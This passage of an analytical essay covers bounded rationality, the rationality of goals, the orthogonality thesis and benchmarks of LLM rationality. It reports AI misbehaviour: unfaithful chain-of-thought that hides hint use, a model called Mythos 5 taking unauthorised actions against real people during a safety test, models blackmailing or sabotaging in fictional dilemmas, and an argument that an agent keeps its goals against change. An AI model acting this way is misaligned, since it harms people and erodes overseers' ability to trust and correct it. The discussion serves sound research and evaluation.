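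This works well for the bat and ball but less well for harder cases. Thorstad describes a mother so occupied with work, food and her children's education that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. He says that she divided her attention rationally, but that taking the loan was irrational and her family can blame her for it. But it is hard to see what she should have done differently, because she could have worked out the better choice only by neglecting something more urgent. Calling the loan irrational seems to mean judging it by a calculation she could not make without that neglect, which is the standard of perfect rationality that theories of bounded rationality were meant to replace.

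Level separation shows that each decision can have a rational answer even if nobody solves all the levels at once. Thorstad also thinks that people usually face only the first few levels, because they can't really choose how they deliberate beyond that. Something other than deliberation, such as habit or training, then has to settle the remaining questions. With bounded optimality, the designer settles them by choosing the program. This also takes effort, but the designer does it only once and the agent benefits on every decision. In the mail sorter, the best sequence of networks is found before the first letter arrives.

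### Success and good deliberation

Bounded optimality is the most precise standard for an agent with limited time and computing power, but it may not capture what Simon meant by appropriate deliberation. Russell and Subramanian judge a program entirely by what happens when it runs. They care first about what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

The patient described earlier chose an operation because it came first on the leaflet. If a clinic always lists the best treatment first, a program that picks the first treatment is bounded-optimal for that clinic's patients, even though it does almost no deliberating. No other program is more accurate, and hardly any could be faster.

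Part of the answer is that V is an average over many environments. One lucky choice doesn't make a program bounded-optimal, and if **E** includes clinics that list treatments alphabetically, a program that compares the treatments will do better. Simon's idea of appropriate deliberation is also tied to success. He describes computational mathematics as a normative theory of procedural rationality, and that field ranks methods by how much computing they need to solve a problem. By that measure, an appropriate procedure is largely one that works well for the computing it uses.

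A more serious question is where the probabilities in **E** come from. Suppose a team has excellent evidence that a disease is rare in some region and builds a quick diagnostic program that seldom looks for it, but the disease turns out to be common there. The program was never bounded-optimal if **E** contains the true frequencies, but it may have been if **E** contains the probabilities the team had good reason to accept. Only the second reading fits the idea that a decision can be procedurally rational whatever the outcome. Russell and Subramanian say only that the designer has a probability distribution, so their definition allows both readings.

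Even on the second reading, the standard applies mainly to the designers' deliberation and only indirectly to the program's. The program may work for reasons that nobody can state, and Russell and Subramanian accept this. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department selects its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A rejected applicant might reasonably want more than an assurance that the procedure works well on average.

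### How language models spend their time

A language model that reasons before answering faces much the same problem as the mail sorter, because every extra line of reasoning takes time and money. Some developers let the user control how much the model thinks, for example through the effort setting in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The user judges roughly how much thinking a kind of question deserves, and the model allocates its reasoning within that setting.

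Qian and He's results on voting among a model's answers can be used to estimate what extra thought is worth. Going from 2 answers to 32 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's shortfall on harder mathematics problems by 0.239, or about 0.008 for each extra answer. On average, an extra answer was therefore worth generating only if it cost less than about 0.8 percent of the value of solving the problem. The first few extra answers probably helped most, so the last few were probably worth less than this average.

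Sometimes a newer model is both faster and better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. By the formula q − ct, Astra is better whatever weight c a user gives to each minute. If the slower model had scored higher, the choice would have depended on that weight, which differs between users.

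Agents that work unattended may also fail to stop. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of AI agents in use today. Foster traces it partly to how operating systems treat running programs. An operating system can limit a program's memory or running time, but it has no representation of the program's goal, so it can't compare what another hour of running would achieve with the resources it would use.

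Models can think too much or too little about a question. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied overthinking and gives the example of a reasoning model that worked out 2 plus 3 in 13 different ways. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that similar models often switched away from a promising approach to a hard problem too early. Discouraging them from switching made their answers more accurate without any retraining, so in that case the models needed to use their time differently rather than have more of it. All these models are now old, and the balance between thinking too much and too little may be different in current ones.

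The research group Epoch AI has recent evidence that models stop too early. It tests them on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

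That preference might explain the reliance on first attempts. An agent decides whether to keep searching by comparing what it has with what it could expect to find. If the person looking for a hotel mistakes a room worth 60 for one worth 85, they will stop searching even though their aspiration level of 80 is right and another check would be worth 8 and cost only 2. A model that overrates its first draft would stop too soon in the same way. Alternatively, the models may have been unable to produce anything better, in which case stopping was sensible. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to make the models try again and see whether the later attempts improved enough to justify the extra computation.

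A model's written reasoning may not reveal why it stopped thinking or why it made the choice it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

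A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be a better guide to how it reached its answer on long problems, where it needs notes to get there. This doesn't matter for bounded optimality, which concerns only results. But someone who wants to know whether a model deliberated well can't tell just by reading its reasoning, because the model could set out the case for each of four answers and then choose the one the professor in the hint liked.

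## Whether goals themselves can be irrational

An agent could have accurate beliefs, deliberate for the right amount of time and act effectively while pursuing an absurd goal. The economist Amartya Sen imagines someone who sees a man cutting off his own toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one. This is hard to fault as advice about means. Thin and broad accounts of rationality differ on whether the man is also irrational for wanting to cut off his toes.

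### Hume's view and its rivals

The thin view goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that people can use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that this knowledge moves them to act only if they want something. Someone who knows that aspirin relieves headaches will take one only if they want the headache to stop. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Any standard for judging a goal would have to be either a fact, which motivates nobody by itself, or another goal, which would also have to be judged.

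Hume did allow some criticism of desires. A patient may want a drug only because they wrongly believe that it works, or may choose means that won't get them what they want. Hume thought the fault in such cases was in the belief. A desire can also conflict with something the person wants more. A thin theorist can therefore tell the man with the knife that his toes aren't diseased, if he thinks they are, or that he will miss being able to walk easily. If the man has no false beliefs and no conflicting wishes, the thin theorist can't criticise him further. The thin view doesn't favour selfish goals either. Cowen (2001) points out in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?* that the economic theory of consumer choice regularly accommodates altruism.

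The sociologist Max Weber used the word "rational" more widely. In *Economy and Society*, he distinguished instrumentally rational action, which a person chooses for its expected results, from value-rational action, which a person chooses because they believe it is valuable in itself, whether or not it succeeds. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion because their religion forbids it is acting value-rationally. Weber noted that the more absolute such a commitment is, the more irrational it looks by instrumental standards, because the person pays less attention to consequences. But Weber was describing kinds of action, and a fanatic can act as value-rationally as a saint, so his distinction doesn't provide a test of which values are worth having.

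Cowen uses the term "expressive rationality" for the question of whether we have the right ends or values, as distinct from whether we formed them in a sensible way. The philosopher John Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If this person chose that life after careful reflection, they would have formed their values sensibly, but most people would still doubt that those values were the right ones. Besold and Uckelman borrow Cowen's terms in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* and add that people, unlike machines, can act without any clear goal in mind. If so, measuring how well people reach their goals would miss part of what they do.

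Other theorists of broad rationality have tried to judge goals without listing the right ones. Jon Elster, whose 1983 book *Sour Grapes* distinguished thin from broad rationality, looked at how people form their desires. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A patient who can't get a hip operation might similarly stop caring about long walks. Elster thought a desire is defective if it adjusts in this way without the person's awareness. Others defend such desires if the person would endorse them on reflection, since learning to want what one can have is often sensible.

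The philosopher Robert Nozick admitted in 1993 that there was "no adequate theory" of the rationality of goals in themselves. He still offered partial tests, and one of them, which he called rational integration, became central to Stanovich's account of human rationality.

### The smoker who would rather not want to smoke

Stanovich explains rational integration in his 2011 book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*. The blog post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces the passage. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.) His example is a smoker called John. The process works like this:

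1. John prefers smoking to not smoking. This is a first-order preference, because it is about what to do.
2. He thinks about that preference as a fact about himself that could have been otherwise. Stanovich calls this metarepresentation. John has to imagine wanting something different while keeping the imagined desire separate from his actual one.
3. He compares the two and finds that he would prefer to prefer not smoking. This is a second-order preference. If S is smoking and N is not smoking, his first-order preference is S ≻ N, and his second-order preference is (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).
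4. The two preferences conflict, so John lacks rational integration. He may feel alienated from his own choice each time he lights up.
5. He can then evaluate the conflict itself. If his wish to be free of the desire matters more to him than the desire does, this third-order judgement ratifies the second-order preference. He feels more pressure to change, and may join a programme for quitting or stay out of smoky bars. If smoking matters more to him, he probably won't take such steps, and in time he may stop wishing that he didn't want to smoke.

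People could in principle keep adding levels, but Stanovich considers three a realistic limit for most of us in matters that don't involve other people.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced second-order desires in a 1971 paper. He used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which ones it has, and he thought that animals and human babies were wantons. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner is also a wanton. It can compare moving with staying put, but not wanting clean floors with wanting something else, because its performance measure scores only squares and moves. Stanovich thinks simpler minds choose more consistently, partly because trying to bring one's desires into line can make them less stable. John's choice, for example, then depends more on whether he has just seen his doctor or just walked into a bar.

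People who are able to criticise their own desires may not do so. Stanovich therefore separates the ability from the motive, which he identifies with the philosopher David Velleman's "desire to act in accordance with reasons". He calls it the master rationality motive and suggests that its strength varies between people. If he is right, a very intelligent person might be able to examine their goals but seldom feel any need to. Preliminary research on related traits suggests that psychologists could measure the motive, but it does not yet show that people who have more of it end up with better-integrated desires.

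Rational integration is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. John can meet it equally well by losing his taste for cigarettes or by no longer minding that he smokes. Someone who enjoys cruelty and is glad to enjoy it already meets it. The test extends the consistency requirement from choices to preferences about preferences, and it has the same limitation, because consistent preferences can still be appalling. A thin theorist could accept most of it, and Hume would presumably accept that one desire can be about another.

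### How much authority a second-order preference has

Philosophers have often treated a person's highest-level desire as the true self. Stanovich disagrees, and compares self-criticism to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a ship at sea. They can replace any rotten plank while standing on the others, but the planks they stand on may also be rotten. Similarly, a second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences, may itself be flawed, because people can pick up harmful ideals from those around them.

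In Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is stealing and is ashamed of not wanting to turn Jim in. Huck's first-order sympathy is better than the ideal he judges it by. If he had achieved rational integration by living up to that ideal, he would have betrayed his friend. In a more trivial case, the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagines wanting a Porsche, wishing not to want one, and deciding to get rid of the wish rather than the desire because the wish spoils the fun.

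Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires. Adding them to a conflict means that more desires compete, but it gives none of them special standing. A more specific version of this objection is that John's second-order preference is about what he wants, not about smoking. Refusing tonight's cigarette therefore satisfies that preference only to the extent that refusing helps to change what he wants.

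Some invented numbers make the consequences clearer. Suppose that tonight's cigarette is worth 5 to John, and that losing his desire to smoke would be worth 200. If refusing one cigarette raises his chance of losing the desire by 1 percentage point, refusing is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2, and he should smoke. If a programme for quitting costs him effort worth 20 but raises the chance by 30 points, it is worth 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40, and he should join. (Taking one cigarette at a time could mislead him, since refusing for a month might help far more than thirty times as much as refusing once.)

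This calculation supports the view that rationality can be defined entirely as achieving goals without leaving anything out. It uses a single utility function that scores John's desires as well as his actions, and a designer could write a similar one for a machine. The difficulty is the figure of 200, which John might put lower when he craves a cigarette than when he has just put one out. Nothing in the calculation determines which figure to use, and it gives no grounds for criticizing him if he sincerely chooses zero. John has to reflect on his desires before the utility function can include the results.

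### Intelligence and goals in artificial agents

The best-known application of the thin view to machines is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might therefore have no final goal except counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

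Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and on that definition his orthogonality thesis is very plausible. A program that searches for the action with the highest expected utility works the same way whatever the utilities are. If someone reverses the sign of every score in a chess program, the program will try to lose as skillfully as it previously tried to win. Bostrom adds that Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. For example, even if beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves, they might not do so in every possible mind.

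The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from this modest claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. How likely a machine is to have a given goal depends on how people build and train it, which the thesis doesn't cover.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence as follows:

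1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence like ours, but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

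In their view, the argument still fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and an agent that far surpasses us in general should be able to do the same. If it means only instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they process only what is on the board, and a Go program would have to process more than that to be dangerous.

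Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it would need to have to be dangerous, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. The standard argument requires that the program can have these thoughts but can't have others, such as that keeping promises is better than breaking them or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find that line arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can work out what is relevant to its situation would stop before realising that it ought to examine its goals.

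One answer is that the general isn't examining her final goal either. She gives up a battle to help win the war, which is instrumental reasoning with a longer view. In the same way, a Go program could look beyond the board and protect its power supply without questioning whether winning matters.

A second answer is that the machine could have all the thoughts on the list and not be moved by them. Suppose a machine that cares only about paperclips asks itself whether to start caring about staples instead. If it keeps its present goal, it will make 100 paperclips a day. If it changes, it will make 100 staples and no paperclips. It has to compare these futures by some standard, and the only one it cares about is paperclips, so it keeps its goal. More generally, for an agent with utility function U that considers adopting another function V,

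EU(keep U) ≥ EU(adopt V), with both sides measured by U,

because an agent that keeps U will go on choosing whatever scores best by U. (The inequality can fail if other people would reward the agent for changing.) On this account, the machine does reflect on its goal, and its reflection gives it a reason to leave the goal alone.

Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of answer and describe two assumptions that could support it. One is relativism, the view that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection cannot reveal a better one. They reply that people who warn about AI seldom state this assumption, let alone defend it, and that it is hard to reconcile with calling human extinction a risk. The other assumption is that a machine could see what is right without being motivated to do it. They grant that this is possible but say that it needs substantial support, and that anyone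 who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

That last claim seems mistaken. A machine that understands morality perfectly and makes paperclips anyway combines great intelligence with a bizarre final goal, which the thesis says is possible. Müller and Cannon also overstate the thesis when they describe it as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Even if that ability grew steadily with intelligence, and most intelligent agents used it well, exceptions could still be possible.

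Their objection is more effective against confident predictions. People really do revise their goals, perhaps because they have many goals that conflict, and reflection often begins with a conflict. A machine with a single fixed utility function has no such conflict, but a machine that learned from human writing might have plenty. One can't infer what it would do from what a paperclip maximiser would do. Stanovich's distinction between ability and motive applies here too, since a machine might be perfectly able to examine its goals and have no inclination to. Nor would reflection necessarily make a machine safe. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. (They don't advocate this position.)

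### When a model's judgement and conduct differ

Language models can express every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. Any current chatbot, for example, can explain why keeping promises is better than breaking them. For these systems, at least, the important question is whether the judgements a model expresses govern what it does, not which thoughts are accessible to it.

An artificial agent's actions sometimes don't match what it says about them when asked. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took serious unauthorised actions against real people unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They either let the model continue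 its task or stopped it and asked about what it was doing. The model often went ahead in situations where, when asked, it said that the action would harm real people. Adding evidence that the people were real improved the model's answers but not its conduct.

Several other models showed a similar gap, though its size depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person affected was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in fewer models. They suggest that the model's training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without detailed information about the training.

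The model only superficially resembles John, who smokes while wishing that he didn't want to. John has the wish and the craving at the same time, and he feels the conflict. The model gave its judgement in a separate exchange, and when it acted, it often didn't consider harm at all. When it did consider the people affected, it often concluded, for bad reasons, that they were not real. Anthropic, which investigated the behaviour itself, calls this biased reasoning and identifies a second fault, recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning is a failure of epistemic rationality because it concerns what the model took to be true, and a model could reason this way without having any preferences about its preferences.

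The judgement the model expressed was also only first-order. "This would harm people" is about an action, whereas rational integration requires a preference about preferences. To show a lack of integration, someone would need evidence that the model disfavours its own tendency to put the task first, and that this attitude persists across situations. Even that evidence might mislead. A reader of *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to distinguish a real wish not to want cigarettes from the mere belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. The problem is worse with a language model, because developers train it to give good answers, and it may give them whether or not they reflect what guides its actions. For now, "inconsistency" describes the finding better than "lack of integration".

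### Training on reasons and training on cases

If a model's conduct doesn't match its stated values, its developer can train it on the right conduct or on the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then tested each version in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often each version did so.

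The first set consisted of about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, each with a response in which the model did nothing wrong. For the second, the researchers used the same kind of dilemma but generated the responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, which they removed before training. The model behaved well in both sets but was more likely to reason explicitly about ethics in the second. In a third set, a user described a difficult situation and the model gave thoughtful advice, without facing a dilemma itself. This advice was in line with the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it intends Claude to have.

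| Training examples | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like dilemmas brought little improvement outside the tests. Training on such dilemmas can therefore remove the misbehaviour in tests that would have alerted developers to a wider problem.

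The model may have learned the reasons and then acted on them. The comparison between the first two sets supports this, since they showed the same conduct but different reasoning. But the responses may also have differed in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their results. Training on advice did very little unless Claude had first reviewed each draft against the relevant part of Anthropic's document and rewritten it. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 percent, hardly better than with no such training.

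That rewriting partly resembles John's joining a programme for quitting. In both cases, a standard for what to value leads to new examples of conduct, which change the dispositions behind later conduct. In Claude's case, though, Anthropic supplied the standard and decided to apply it. People also get most of their ideals from others, as Huck did, so coming from outside doesn't by itself disqualify a value. But John could come to reject his ideal after living with it, and the experiment didn't test whether Claude could do the same with good reason.

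Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended values and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models still gave different answers when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. So did Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had trained with the improved methods. A model can evidently describe a character's values without fully adopting them as its own.

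Anthropic says it has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, so it presumably used them on Mythos 5 as well. If so, they didn't prevent what happened in July. That is compatible with the results on the fictional dilemmas, where the ethical choice is the main feature of the situation and a model that has learned to reason about ethics has an obvious occasion to do so. In a long technical task, the model first has to notice that there is an ethical choice to make. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them.

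## What human rationality tests measure when machines take them

Like fictional ethical dilemmas, rationality tests can give a misleading picture of a model. Psychologists designed the tests for people, and a score that is informative about a person may mean something different, or very little, for a language model.

### From psychology experiment to benchmark

A researcher who gives a language model the bat-and-ball problem has to choose a version of the problem, a prompt, a scoring method, and a group of people to compare the model with, and each of these choices involves an assumption.

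Psychologists use the item to see whether someone stops to check a tempting wrong answer. Giving it to a model assumes that the model is prone to the same wrong answer. If the model has read the solution hundreds of times, or can't subtract, we can't tell from its answer whether it checked.

When a model takes a rationality test, the prompt sets the conditions that a laboratory would set for a human. The researcher has to decide whether to tell the model that it is being tested, whether to let it reason before answering, and who it should answer as. A researcher who uses only one prompt is assuming that other sensible prompts would produce much the same answer.

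A scoring rule works only if there is a right answer and the scoring program reads the replies correctly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error in how its own first version read replies. Models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the researchers estimated a measure of rationality from their moves. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, often used up its allowance of 1,024 tokens (fragments of text) before it answered, and the program recorded every empty reply as a defection. Blanks made up 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 recorded moves, so its apparent rationality came largely from the way the program scored empty replies.

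Comparing a model with people assumes that both answered the same questions under similar conditions. It also requires deciding what one model corresponds to, since a hundred answers from one model are not like answers from a hundred people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated answers from the same model varied very little, so to compare models with the whole spread of human answers, they had to ask each model to describe a spread of answers.

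### Errors that came and went

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology. It solved six and made typical human mistakes on the other six. These mistakes included the tempting wrong answers to the Linda problem and to all three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, one of which is the bat-and-ball problem.

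Those twelve answers might have passed for an ordinary participant's, but GPT-3 made serious errors when Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly. It solved the selection task when the cards were listed as A, K, 4, 7, but not when they were listed as 4, 7, A, K. When Binz and Schulz wrote that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They tested people and ten OpenAI models. These are the percentages of each kind of answer for people and three of the models:

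| | Correct | Tempting error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The earliest and smallest models could not follow the puzzles, so their answers were mostly neither correct nor the intuitive wrong answers that people tend to give. As models improved, they made these human errors more often at first, then stopped making them. A model that makes few human errors may therefore be either solving the puzzles or failing to follow them.

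Most of the classic items are now too easy to show which models reason better. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found.

### Six domains and one scale

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines tests from six domains. The table gives one example from each.

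| Domain | Example | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaire on managing emotions | Reporting more control |
| Cognitive science | Selection task | Choosing the right cards |
| Decision-making | Guessing the job of someone from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors | Saying "nurse", however much the description suggests a doctor |
| Economics | Questionnaire on risk | Reporting less risk-taking |
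| Game theory | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Defecting |
| Collective rationality | Prisoner's dilemma, repeated without end | High payoffs for the players |

The results were converted to a scale from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational), and the human scores came from earlier studies. The more advanced models were less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases, but most models did worse than people in game theory. Google's text-bison had the highest average, 0.78. People averaged 0.72, and chatglm2-6b, the smallest model, averaged 0.36.

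The paper appeared in September 2025, but the 20 models in its main comparison date from 2022 to 2024, so most were already old. A few reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, took only the cognitive science tests. The scores therefore provide little evidence about current models, but other benchmarks have the same scoring problems.

One problem affects the comparison in game theory. Zhou and colleagues had no human data for one of the six games, an auction, so the 0.72 for people can't include it. Their printed scoring formula for the auction also gives 0 to a bidder who offers exactly what the item is worth to them, which is the best strategy. (Presumably the real calculation subtracts the result from 1.)

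A deeper problem concerns what counts as rational. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 40 points each and two defectors get 25 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator 12. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the score is the rate of defection. When the game repeats without end, the score is

efficiency = (payoff − lowest possible payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

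With the payoffs above, two players who always cooperate each score (40 − 12)/(50 − 12) = 0.74, and two who always defect each score 0.34. The same move therefore raises the score in one domain and lowers it in the other.

This is defensible, because the games differ. Suppose each player responds to a defection by defecting in every later round. A player who defects first then gains 10 points now but loses 15 in each later round, so defecting doesn't raise the player's expected total if there is always at least a 40 percent chance of another round. But permanent defection is also stable, since neither player can score higher by changing strategy alone. A test that marks down permanent defection therefore applies a standard for groups as well as one for individuals.

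Zhou and colleagues report that models were mostly less rational than people in the game theory domain but more rational in cooperation and coordination. A simple habit of cooperating could produce both results. An average for each domain doesn't show whether a model understands the difference between the games. Finding that out would require comparing its moves in the two versions.

The human scores are also hard to interpret because people may not share the goal given to the model. The sample prompts for the games tell the model to maximise its own earnings. A person who cooperates may have another goal, as may someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game, but cooperating still lowers the human average.

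### Questionnaires about oneself

In the psychology domain, a model rates statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" from 1 to 6. Zhou and colleagues treat controlling one's emotions and enjoying hard thinking as rational. Even in people, these traits are only loosely related to rationality. Someone may enjoy hard thinking but do it badly, or hide their anger and then make a spiteful decision.

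It is also unclear whether a language model's answers describe anything. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 preferred deliberation to intuition, as people did, and their average ratings differed from people's by less than 7 percent. The study's explanation is that the models' training text probably expresses this preference often. A model can learn from such text to rate deliberation highly, even if it does not think carefully itself.

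Something like this may have happened in *Rationality Check!*, where every model rated its own decision-making style as more rational than people rate theirs. This apparently included a small Llama model that answered only about 12 percent of a set of reasoning questions correctly.

The economics questionnaires and the economics task on loss aversion score caution in opposite ways. On the questionnaires, reporting less risk-taking counts as more rational. In the loss aversion task, the model can accept an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, which is worth $15 on average, and reluctance to accept counts as less rational. Expected utility theory doesn't favour caution or boldness in general, so neither scoring rule follows from it.

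### What a total conceals

The overall score in cognitive science is a plain average of 17 scores, several of them from questionnaires. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both average 0.68, but for different reasons:

| Test | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a conclusion in the light of new information | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Avoiding the illusion of control | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.68 |

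A small difference in total score can also come from a single test. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.79 overall and o1 scored 0.77, and nearly all of this difference comes from a test of whether models judge arguments by their logic or by how believable the conclusion is. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.00 on that test and o1 scored 0.75. Ranking one model above the other on this basis would be unwise.

A total score makes sense if its parts measure the same thing, or if someone has decided how much each part matters. Psychologists can check whether people who do well on one test also do well on related ones. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 54 open-weight models on 13 tasks. Grouping the tasks by the ability they supposedly share did not reliably improve prediction over grouping them at random.

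Zhou and colleagues found that scores in the domains they tested were mostly positively correlated, and that larger models scored higher. Those correlations could reflect general ability. Stanovich and West found that rationality in people is only modestly related to intelligence, but in models the same kinds of test may measure something much closer to intelligence.

### STEER's report card

The STEER benchmark divides decision theory and game theory into 64 elements, such as obeying transitivity, and arranges them so that a failure on a complex task can be traced to a simpler one. It presents the results as a report card whose weights the user can set, rather than as a single fixed total. For example, someone choosing a model to bid in auctions can emphasise strategy, while someone who wants help with a household budget can ignore it.

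The latest version, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), adds 58 elements for markets in which each buyer or seller is too small to affect the price. One element is how much a firm should produce to maximise its profit. Raman and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Researchers gave 21,000 questions to 27 models, from Llama 2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview. Only o1-preview achieved top performance on every element tested, and most of the other large models did poorly on at least a few. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the value lost when something such as a tax prevents worthwhile trades. These models are now old, but knowing that a model makes this specific error is more useful to a developer than knowing that its overall rationality score is 0.68.

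The report card's scores still leave some doubt about what they measure because the questions are multiple-choice. Raman and colleagues found that models often worked from the options to the answer instead of deriving it. For example, if the task is to choose which of four numbers of loaves maximises a bakery's profit, a model can calculate the profit for each and pick the highest without knowing how to find the best number when no options are given, as the bakery's owner would have to.

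### Questions the model has seen before

To check whether models were recalling answers, Zhou and colleagues altered three famous tests and gave both versions to eight models. They changed "John" to "Mr. WERITO" in one question. In another, about lily pads that double in area every day, they changed the time taken to cover a lake from 48 days to 24. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, while DeepSeek-V2.5's score fell from 0.647 to 0.588. All the scores are multiples of one seventeenth, so there were apparently 17 questions and DeepSeek got only one fewer right on the altered version. Zhou and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to the tests doesn't affect the results much.

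Their check can detect a model that has memorised the exact wording, but not one that has memorised the method. The lily pads double every day, so they cover half the lake one day before they cover all of it. A model that has learned to subtract 1 will answer 47 when the lake takes 48 days to cover, and 23 when it takes 24.

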